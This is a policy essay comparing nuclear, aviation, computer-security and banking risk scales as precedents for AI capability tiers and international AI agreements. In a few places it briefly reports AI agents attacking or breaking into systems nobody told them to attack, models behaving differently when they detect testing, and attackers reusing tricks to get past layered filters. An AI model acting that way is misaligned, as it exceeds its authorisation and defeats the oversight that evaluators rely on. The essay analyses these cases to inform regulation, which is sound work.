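| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 | Explosion of a Soviet waste tank, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | No criterion | A worker suffers radiation burns |
| 2 | Incident | No criterion | A member of the public receives over 10 millisieverts |
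| 1 | Anomaly | No criterion | A member of the public exceeds the legal yearly dose |

Officials rate an event separately on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and loss of the backup protections known as defence in depth. Its overall rating is the highest of the three. Three Mile Island reached level 5 because of the damage to the reactor, although little radioactive material escaped.

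The manual gives a worked example that closely resembles the 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain. The fire released 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 of caesium-137. Each terabecquerel of caesium counts as 40 of iodine, so the total lies between

500 + (20 × 40) = 1,300

and

700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300

Both figures fall within level 5. The IAEA admits that the choice of iodine was "somewhat arbitrary", but this does little harm because every country uses the same conversion table.

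Most events on the scale hurt nobody. If a backup system fails but another one prevents an accident, officials can rate the event as high as level 3, depending on how many independent layers of protection remained and how bad the accident could have been. The IAEA included these near misses because a scale based only on actual harm would have put nearly all of them at zero.

### Fukushima's three ratings

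Each participating country appoints a national officer, who posts ratings for events on its territory. The IAEA encourages countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, if possible, and to issue a provisional rating when the facts are uncertain. More than 60 countries had joined by the time of the 2009 manual.

Provisional ratings can change a lot. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant on 11 March 2011, Japanese regulators first rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. At first they rated the reactors separately and had no good estimate of the total release. The lower of two official estimates in April was 370,000 terabecquerels, more than seven times the boundary for level 7. That level has no upper limit, so the scale does not distinguish between the worst accidents. Planète Énergies' *International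 Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* lists both Fukushima and Chernobyl at level 7, although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much.

Japan ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, when the accident was still rated level 4, so the low early rating did not decide the emergency response. This was in line with IAEA guidance, which tells countries not to base emergency action on INES or use it to compare the safety of different facilities or countries. National regulators use separate rules to decide whether to license a reactor or shut one down. The US regulator, the NRC, doesn't require plant operators to classify events on the scale, though it sends the IAEA its own ratings for events at level 2 or above.

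INES is therefore a weak precedent for tiers that determine in advance who may use a model. Countries share the scale's terms and much of its measurement, but each country rates its own events and a rating carries no penalty. This probably made it easier for so many countries to join.

### An event scale for AI

INES is a better model for reporting AI incidents. American and European rules define reportable incidents differently, so a government would struggle to compare reports made under both. A shared scale could help without agreement on thresholds for releasing models.

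An event scale would be most useful for near misses. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters for contractors led to no known weapon, so it would rate zero on a scale of actual harm. It would rate higher on a scale that counted failed safeguards, and a government could see whether other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, and that incident should also be rated on more than the damage it caused.

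But people rating AI incidents would lack much of what nuclear officials have. To rate a near miss under INES, nuclear officials need to know the worst accident the plant could have had, which engineers can estimate from the amount of radioactive material on site. No comparable inventory exists of what a general-purpose model could have helped someone do. AI incidents also have no common unit, so officials would have to decide how many dollars of cyber damage count as much as one death. They could agree on a conversion table, as was done for caesium and iodine, but it would be based mainly on value judgments, whereas the iodine table is based on measured effects of radiation on the body.

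A country might also be tempted to understate an incident at one of its leading companies. INES gives other countries' officers some protection against this, because the form each officer submits explains the basis of the rating. An AI version would need at least the same explanation, and probably a right for other countries to ask for evidence.

### Failure rates in aviation

In aviation, unlike under INES, classification comes before any harm occurs. An airliner design needs a certificate before it can enter service, and the manufacturer must show that the aircraft's systems are safe enough. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one way to do this. The guidance is advisory, so a manufacturer can propose another method, but the regulation behind it is binding.

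The manufacturer lists the ways systems could fail and classifies each one by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The last column gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software.

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
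| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

The figure for catastrophic failures dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

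1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Two of the three inputs were rough round numbers, no better founded than many of the estimates in AI risk models. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same values, because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. An AI regulator could also start from rough figures, but only a record of use would show whether they were right. Aviation built its record from accidents that killed at most a few hundred people each. If the first clear evidence that an AI threshold was too lax were an engineered pandemic, far more people could die before the regulator tightened the threshold.

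The rate also depends on counting flight hours. An AI service could count requests instead, but a failure rate that sounds tiny might be unacceptable if the service handles enough of them. If it handled 2 billion requests a day, one failure per billion requests would mean about two failures a day.

### What the numbers leave out

Confirming with 95% confidence that an aircraft fails only once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours of flying without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. So engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of components. If two independent systems each fail once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours.

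This calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both systems. The FAA therefore has a separate rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, they count as one. The FAA also warns that a design can meet the numerical target and still not comply, for instance if experience shows that the failure does happen.

Aviation regulators cannot quantify every risk. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to estimate the probability of crew errors. Evacuations also differ so much that it has found no way to calculate the risk from failures of certain emergency equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. This precedent supports requiring specific safeguards for AI where nobody can calculate how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

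The system also depends on manufacturers classifying failures correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. American investigators found that Boeing had classified such a malfunction as only "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. That classification allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. In 2020 Congress ordered changes to certification, and the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failures and how long pilots take to respond.

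AI developers make similar judgments when they decide how much harm a model could do and how well their monitoring would detect it. If a model's tier determined every later test and safeguard, an outside body would need to check the original classification as closely as the test results.

### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can measure how fast metal parts wear out, but software fails because it contains a mistake, and it fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise. The FAA notes that testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. Developers therefore try to prevent and find errors through planned work called development assurance, which must be more rigorous when the effects of a malfunction could be more severe.

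DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, applies this principle through five levels. Level A software has 71 objectives to meet, level B 69, level C 62, level D 26 and level E none. At level A, someone other than the developer must check 30 of the objectives, compared with 5 at level C. At the upper levels, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code.

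The tests also become more demanding. Suppose an alarm should sound when an aircraft is flying low and its landing gear is up. At level C, testers have to run every instruction, so one test that sounds the alarm would cover the instruction that triggers it. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the altitude condition false, and one with only the gear condition false.

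Level A means only that the software's developers worked and checked their work to the strictest standard. Meeting every objective does not establish a failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours.

### Whether AI tiers could set the rigour of the evidence

AI tiers could work similarly. A regulator could base the amount and quality of evidence a company must provide on how bad the outcome would be if the safeguards failed, rather than on whether the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A low tier might require the company's own tests. A higher one might require more trials, longer attempts to draw out the model's abilities, and assessors the company did not choose. The highest might also require someone outside the company to repeat the main tests.

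This could make companies' evidence more comparable even when their risk estimates are not. It would help in biology, where experts cannot agree on the chance of an attack but could probably agree that an engineered pandemic belongs in the worst class. It also suits the companies' practice of applying safeguards when they can't rule out a danger, since the tier would determine how hard they had to try to rule it out.

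Aviation's levels are hard to apply to frontier models because they rely on engineers knowing what each aircraft program is for. Engineers can put the flight controls at level A and the passengers' films at level E. A frontier model does many jobs, and if regulators classified it by the worst thing anyone could do with it, every leading model might end up in the top tier. The tier would then set a common standard of evidence for these models but would not distinguish between them.

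The method is easier to apply to the safeguards. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons has a single function, and people can judge how bad a failure would be. The software that sends each conversation through the filter is mostly ordinary code, which developers could trace and test much as aviation developers do. The gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic looks like an error that tracing requirements to tests should catch.

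The filter itself is harder to assure because it is usually a neural network. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, so the code has no instructions to match with each requirement. The same is true of the main model, and running every line of the program that operates it would reveal almost nothing about what the model will do. A regulator could copy aviation's principle that worse outcomes demand stronger assurance, but would have to write new objectives.

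It would also have to revise them much faster. By the 1980s the American and European authorities had aligned their rules for analysing aircraft systems, apart from one substantive difference. The Europeans had a "hazardous" class, which the FAA did not formally add until August 2024. Slow agreement did little harm in aviation because the two sides' numbers already matched and aircraft designs stay in service for decades. If an AI standard took as long, the models it described would no longer be in use.

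### Deliberate attacks

All three industries treat deliberate harm separately from accidents. The IAEA tells countries not to use INES for malicious acts. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers consider in their safety analysis. WHO distinguishes biosafety, which prevents accidental exposure and release, from biosecurity, which guards against theft and misuse, and covers biosecurity mostly in other guidance. Anthropic modelled its levels on those used in biosafety, although much of the danger it had in mind came from deliberate misuse.

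An attacker makes failures less independent. Suppose a company has three filters, and each misses 1 in 100 harmful requests. If their misses were unrelated, one harmful request in a million would get past all three, and 10,000 attempts would have about a 1% chance of succeeding even once. But if a trick that beats the first filter has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, one request in 400 would get through, and 10,000 attempts would produce about 25 successes. The attacker can then reuse the best trick and publish it, which has no equivalent when an aircraft part breaks.

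The aviation method is therefore a poor guide to the chance that someone will misuse a model. It is better suited to malfunctions, such as an AI agent attacking a system that nobody told it to attack. Still, unlike aircraft parts, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

The rule against single failures is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require a probability. A top AI tier could require that the failure of any one safeguard not be enough to cause a catastrophe. An auditor could check this by switching off the filters, the account checks and the monitoring one at a time, and having skilled testers attack what remains. If the same trick defeats several safeguards, the auditor would count them as one, following the FAA's approach.

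## Common schemes in computer security and banking

The scales for laboratories, nuclear events and aircraft mostly leave out deliberate attacks, but computer security schemes can't. Common Criteria is an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Governments created it by merging rival scales, much as they would have to do with AI companies' thresholds. Bank capital rules are closer to current AI regulation, because large banks measure much of their own risk under common rules. In 2013, regulators asked 32 of these banks to rate the same borrowers and compared the results.

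### How rival security ratings became one standard

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Each class required both a set of security features and a level of checking, so a simple product could not get a high rating however carefully experts had examined it. In the early 1990s France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their criteria into a set that rated features and checking separately. Canada had a third set. A company that sold one product to all these governments might have to pay for several evaluations.

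The six countries started work on a single standard in 1993 and published the first full version in 1996. Five of them agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted the text in 1999. It took these military allies, whose security agencies already worked together, about five years to move from rival scales to mutual recognition.

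Common Criteria kept the European separation between features and checking. Its seven levels grade only the checking:

| Level | Official description | What the evaluation adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test whether the product works as documented |
| 2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies design information and test results; evaluators repeat a sample |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests, and checks on how the developer controls its work |
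| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators examine the detailed design and source code |
| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a structured notation |
| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Stricter evidence that the design meets its requirements |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about the design |

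### Assurance is not the same as safety

Common Criteria India, the Indian government's certification scheme, warns that a higher level means only that evaluators have verified the product's claims more extensively, not that the product is necessarily more secure. The developer chooses many of those claims in a document called a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them.

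Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. It met requirements written for systems with a well-managed, non-hostile group of users, where any attempts to break in would be casual or accidental. The following summer, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer would have been wrong to read "level 4" as "safe against attackers".

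Using one number for both a model's danger and the strength of the evidence would confuse AI regulators. Suppose two models are below a cyber threshold, one after failing 10 trials of a simulated attack and the other after failing 59. Both would be in the same capability tier, although the evidence for the second is much stronger. A separate assurance level would show regulators how much to rely on each result. Aviation authorities require more assurance where a failure would be more severe, while under Common Criteria buyers decide how much checking they need.

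### Mutual recognition and who enforces it

Under Common Criteria, a developer pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other member states accept without repeating the evaluation. Some members issue certificates and periodically inspect each other's certification bodies. Others only accept certificates, which lets smaller states benefit without running their own scheme. Cyprus became a certificate-accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

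No international authority can punish a member for lax certification. *IEC 15408*, an online encyclopedia article, cites critics who point to the lack of a permanently staffed body to monitor compliance and to weak control over how companies manufacture products after certification. The main pressure comes from buyers. From 2002, American policy required approved evaluations for commercial security products used in national security systems, and a Common Criteria certificate was the main way to comply. Companies took part so they could sell to governments, which joined so that their own companies could sell abroad without a new evaluation in each country.

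China and Russia stayed outside the arrangement. Both adopted the standard's text as a national standard but run their own certification, so a foreign certificate doesn't replace a domestic one. They share the vocabulary and much of the method with the members, but the members don't rely on Chinese or Russian checks either.

The earlier Common Criteria arrangement allowed a member state to refuse to recognise a certificate when it wanted the product to protect classified information. A similar exception in an AI agreement would leave a larger gap. The tiers are supposed to cover AI help with cyber attacks and biological weapons, which is a national security matter, so states could invoke the exception for those risks.

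### Why recognition fell from level 4 to level 2

At first, the members recognised certificates up to level 4. Their shared evaluation manual covered only the first four levels, and the standard described level 4 as the highest that a company could probably reach with an existing product at reasonable cost. The higher levels depended more on expert judgment about attacks, and governments were less willing to delegate that judgment to foreigners.

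Evaluations at Level 4 could already cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and critics complained that evaluators spent much of their time on paperwork that developers had produced for the evaluation. Windows 2000 received its certificate more than two and a half years after it went on sale, by which time Microsoft had released its successor.

Results were also hard to compare. Because developers wrote their own security targets, two firewalls could both hold level 4 certificates for different functions tested in different ways. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* called for "comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results", and for better security without severely affecting price or timely availability.

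Their solution was to have companies, laboratories and governments jointly write a profile for each type of product. A profile for network equipment, for example, can specify which functions the equipment needs and which tests every laboratory must run. According to the Common Criteria Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*, all the members supported joint profiles at a meeting in September 2012, but two objected to limiting recognition to level 2 for products without a joint profile.

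The limit took effect in September 2014 as part of a new arrangement. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, members recognise certificates based on the joint profiles. For other products, they recognise checks up to level 2, as well as checks on the developer's process for fixing flaws. Companies can still get certificates at higher levels, but members don't have to recognise the additional checks. A group of European states kept a separate agreement that covered higher levels, especially for smart cards, where a few specialised laboratories used similar methods.

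The members therefore gave up some depth to get results that different laboratories could reproduce. AI regulators would probably have to do the same. The members' experience favours starting with a specific test for one danger, like the proposed cyber floor, over a general level for the whole model. It also suggests that a small group of states with similar testing skills could recognise more of each other's work than states in a worldwide agreement could.

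Each certificate also covers a particular version of a product, so a developer that changes the product may need to have it assessed again. This would be a bigger problem for AI. A certificate for the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have been misleading about the stronger checkpoint that followed.

### Risk weights and banks' own models

A bank funds its loans partly with debt, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, such as money from shareholders. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets minimum standards for how much capital a bank must have.

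A bank's capital requirement depends on risk weights. The bank multiplies each loan by a percentage that reflects how risky it is, adds up the results and holds capital equal to a required share of the total. If that share is 8%, a $100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% requires $8 million of capital. With a weight of 35%, it requires $2.8 million.

Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, regulators set risk weights for broad categories of loan. Nearly all companies had a weight of 100%, so a loan to a stable multinational needed as much capital as one to a struggling start-up. Banks therefore had some reason to prefer risky borrowers, who paid more interest. The second agreement, in 2004, let banks estimate some of the inputs to the capital calculation themselves, with their supervisor's approval. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, explain that supervisors hoped to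 make the requirements more sensitive to risk and to encourage banks to improve their risk management.

Under the most flexible version, a bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. Regulators supply the formula that turns these estimates into a capital requirement. The estimates resemble the inputs to the expected-harm formula for AI.

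Small differences in the estimates can change how much capital a bank needs. Suppose two banks each lend $100 million to the same company for two and a half years, and both expect to lose 45% of the loan if the company defaults. Bank A puts the yearly chance of default at 1 in 1,000 and Bank B at 1 in 400. Under the 2004 formula, their risk weights are about 30% and 49%. If capital must equal 8% of the risk-weighted loan, Bank A needs about $2.4 million and Bank B about $4 million.

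Neither bank could easily prove the other wrong. A bank that had lent to 100 companies like this one for ten years would have a 37% chance of seeing no defaults if Bank A were right and an 8% chance if Bank B were right, so a record without defaults would only weakly favour Bank A's lower estimate. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks cannot reliably model assets that rarely default, and that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk weights when these determine how much capital they need. AI companies have a similar incentive when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they have even less data on biological weapons than banks have on rare defaults.

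### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

Banks' average risk weights had varied widely for years, but outsiders could not tell whether some banks were optimistic or simply had safer customers. To separate the two, the Committee gave banks a common list of borrowers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the exercise, which used data from June 2012. (An earlier exercise, published by the Basel Committee (2013) that January, had compared 15 banks' estimates for trading portfolios.)

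Thirty-two large banks from 13 jurisdictions took part: 17 from Europe, seven from North America and eight from Asia and Australia. The list of borrowers contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Participants could answer only for borrowers they had dealings with, so that they would report the estimates they used in practice. Each participant estimated the chance that a borrower would default and, if it used the more advanced method, the share of the loan it would lose. To make the loans comparable, the Committee usually told participants to assume an ordinary unsecured loan. Officials then visited 12 of the banks to check the results and look for explanations.

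The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but not on how risky each one was. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Required capital rises in proportion to this estimate, so a bank that expects to lose 45% needs three times as much capital for the same loan as one that expects to lose 15%. Some banks also estimated lower chances of default for borrowers from their own region.

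To express the spread in terms of capital, the Committee calculated how far a bank's reported capital ratio would move from 10% if it replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks. For the outliers, the ratio could shift by as much as two points, to 8% or 12%.

An outlier in this comparison could have been right, because the median is only a typical bank's estimate and the Committee stressed that it didn't know the true risk. The list covered less than 10% of the participants' corporate lending on average, compared with about 44% of their lending to governments. The Committee had to assume that each bank was as strict or lenient with its other large borrowers as with those on the list.

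Much of the variation between banks was legitimate. A separate Committee analysis of more than 100 banks attributed up to three quarters of the differences in credit risk weights to differences in the banks' assets. Without the common list, all the variation could have been blamed on manipulation by a critic or on customers by a bank.

Supervisors can also correct models one by one, but this takes a lot of work. From 2016 to 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed the models of large euro area banks. According to Arnal and Lannoo, it made more than 5,000 findings and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% on the models it examined, but material differences remained.

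### The 72.5% output floor

In December 2017 the Committee's governing body agreed to limit how much banks could gain from using their own models. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the total calculated with the regulators' standard weights. The percentage was the last point the governors settled, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*.

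Arnal and Lannoo reproduce the Committee's own example, in which a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard weights give 140:

floor: 0.725 × 140 = 101.5

The bank must use 101.5 because it is higher than 76. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08. It still benefits from its models, because the standard weights alone would require 11.2.

The floor also narrows the gap between banks' capital requirements. Without it, a second bank with the same assets but more cautious models that gave 110 would need 45% more capital than the first bank. With the floor, it would need only about 8% more, and it would keep its own estimate because 110 is above the minimum.

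This makes capital requirements less accurate. Once the floor determines a bank's requirement, two loans with the same standard weight require the same capital, even if the bank's model correctly rates one as much safer. The bank then has a reason to sell the safer loan and keep the one that pays more interest. Regulators reduced the problem by making the standard weights more detailed and setting the floor well below 100%.

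In some areas the Committee restricted the models directly. For loans to other banks and to large companies, a bank may still estimate the chance of default, but regulators now set the figure for how much of the loan it would lose. For shares in companies, banks may no longer use their own credit models.

### Slow and uneven adoption

The Basel Committee cannot make a country or the EU adopt its standards. National authorities write the standards into law and enforce them on banks, while the Committee publishes grades for how closely each member has followed them. In 2014 it graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade.

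States had other reasons to cooperate. After the debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, but the banks feared losing business to foreign rivals that held less. In 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on a joint standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so other countries had a strong incentive to negotiate, and the Basel agreement followed in 1988. Banks later had an incentive to adopt internal models, because these usually lowered their capital requirements.

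Agreement on the 2017 reforms took much longer. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) describes nearly a decade of negotiations after the financial crisis. The Committee planned to introduce the floor at 50% in 2022 and raise it to 72.5% by 2027, then postponed both dates by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

The EU's floor started at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Some exceptions for particular loans last until 2032, and the EU could extend them to the end of 2036. For the bank in the Committee's example, a 50% floor is 70, which has no effect because the bank's own figure is 76. A 55% floor is 77, barely above that figure. If the exceptions did not apply, the floor would have its full effect on the bank in 2030, 17 years after the exercise that helped to justify it.

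The United Kingdom postponed the start of its Basel III rules to 1 January 2027. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the country wanted more clarity about American plans. The United States withdrew a 2023 proposal after heavy criticism and issued another in March 2026. The new proposal would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, and it has no general output floor. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected the central bank to approve final rules by the end of the year.

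Arnal and Lannoo argue that a floor has little effect once most of the models are gone, so the American plan is not simply a weaker version of the European one. They are more worried about trading, where banks would keep their models and the standard measure could sometimes act as an upper limit on capital instead of a lower one. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* puts the reduction in capital for the largest banks at up to 4.8% for the whole package, including changes unrelated to the floor.

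European banks' trade association has responded by asking the EU to prolong its exceptions and apply the floor only to banking groups as a whole, not to each subsidiary. At a conference reported by Eurofi (2026), an industry speaker said the Basel standards should allow for divergence between countries and try to manage it. Arnal and Lannoo reply that the EU would lose its standing to demand that others keep to the agreement if it weakened the floor. AI companies argue similarly to the banks when they reserve the right to relax safeguards if competitors do. Basel reduces this competitive pressure on individual banks, but some of it moves to the governments that compete to host them.

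The overall record is still better than these disputes suggest. The Basel Committee (2025) reported in October that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions, though this counts floors still being phased in, which may not yet constrain banks. In March 2026, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026), about 75% had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly.

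### Asking AI companies to classify the same model

AI companies could do what the 32 banks did. Several companies would each test the same model and classify it under their own framework, whereas AISI is one institute that tests several companies' models. No company would have to change its thresholds or accept another company's.

The exercise would work best with several models of different ability and two rounds. In the first round, every company would get the same test results and say which threshold each model had reached. In the second, each company would run its own tests. Comparing the rounds would help to separate disagreements over what the evidence means from differences in how companies gather it.

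In an invented example, three companies assess whether models W, X, Y and Z, listed from least to most capable, could help with biological weapons. The table shows which models each company would place above its threshold.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the same test results | X, Y and Z | Y and Z | Y and Z |
| Using its own tests | X, Y and Z | Z only | Y and Z |

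Company A judges the same evidence more strictly than the others, either because its threshold is lower or because it wants more proof that a model is safe. Company B agrees with Company C in the first round but clears model Y in the second, so its testing is the likely cause of the difference. A regulator could ask Company B how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. Today, outsiders see only the second round, with each company assessing its own model, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

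A label alone doesn't show who would get access to a model, as the cases of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview showed. The companies would therefore also need to report what they would do with each model, including which safeguards they would require under each release condition.

Choosing the models would be difficult. With a downloadable model, no company would have to share its secrets, but if the model were far below everyone's thresholds, the companies would all agree and learn little. A stronger model would be more informative, but its owner would have to let rivals test a version without the usual safeguards. A public institute could host the model and supervise the tests.

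Companies might also answer dishonestly. The banks rated their own borrowers, using figures that affected their own capital. An AI company has no such stake in a rival's model and might judge it more strictly than its own, or judge every model strictly because regulators were watching. To discourage this, organisers could require companies to submit their methods beforehand, then compare each company's answers with how it had classified its own models on similar evidence. Only about a dozen frameworks have been published, nine of them with capability thresholds, so the exercise could reveal large disagreements but not measure the typical spread precisely.

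If AI companies also agreed on how models rank by capability in a given area but not on where the danger starts, regulators could use a reference model as the common trigger. Any model at least as capable as the reference in that area would need the agreed safeguards, whatever the company called that level. Everyone would still need a shared way to compare models with the reference, but agreeing on one is easier than agreeing on a probability of catastrophe.

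The exercise would take fewer resources than new legislation and would suit officials who want evidence before they write rules. Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, favours starting with rigorous testing of frontier models rather than with a formal regulatory framework.

### An output floor for AI assessments

Regulators could also adapt the output floor. A company would keep its own assessment, but it could not place a model more than one tier below the result of a standard test. If a model came out at Tier 3 on the standard test and Tier 1 on the company's own assessment, the company would have to apply Tier 2 safeguards. This would partly answer the objection that regulators know too little to set tiers themselves, since they would only limit how far a company could go below the standard result. The size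 of the permitted gap would be a compromise, as the 72.5% floor was in banking.

Governments could set the number of attackers and the harm from a successful attack that companies must assume, much as regulators now set the loss banks assume on a large corporate loan. A company could then not avoid a threshold by assuming that few people would attempt an attack. Cyber attacks are the obvious place to try this because a standard test exists. In biology, where companies haven't accepted one, the Committee's restrictions on banks' risk models are a better guide.

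An AI floor would also need a fixed date for replacing its standard test. The Basel rules had a floor before 2017, but it relied on the 1988 weights, which many countries had stopped using, and national authorities interpreted it differently. An AI test can become saturated within months, after which the floor would no longer separate a careful assessment from a lenient one.

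## What companies and states have agreed so far

Governments and AI companies have relied on summits and voluntary declarations, rather than a standing committee like the one that wrote common rules for banks. Their promises first included shared thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

### The Seoul promise of shared thresholds

The day after companies at the summit promised to publish safety frameworks, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). The ministers planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks.

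The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The signed text is weaker, with only an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, and no provision for what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

The ministers' statement gives two examples of severe risk: models that help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. It does not mention cyber attacks, the danger for which a common test now exists. The ministers also recognised a duty to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, wording that seems to exclude models a company keeps for its own staff. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

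Before the Paris summit, the Brussels think tank CFG suggested a modest start in its *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. Governments would agree on rough thresholds in words, improve them over time, standardise their terms and create national regulators to apply the results. At the summit in February 2025, however, participants only noted "the voluntary commitments launched" at the earlier meetings, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit statement. The British government thought it contained too little on global governance and national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits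 of AI.

The ministers' deadline passed without a shared threshold. The idea returned at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would only require states to meet, which might make the proposal easier to accept, but someone would still have to define the thresholds. President Trump told the Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

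### The White House Accord

A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking that nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
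- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But they did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

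The wording of the third layer limits what an audit can establish. According to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If one company blocks all requests about dangerous viruses and another blocks only the most explicit ones, an auditor could truthfully report that both filters work as intended.

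CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. If all six adopt the same standards, they will share a minimum for how they supervise their models, but not a threshold for how dangerous a model may become before supervision gets stricter. If each company writes its own, the standards may be no more comparable than the frameworks are now.

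### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026 to sign the Paris call for AI safety and security. Both groups signed the same document, whereas in Seoul they had signed separate ones.

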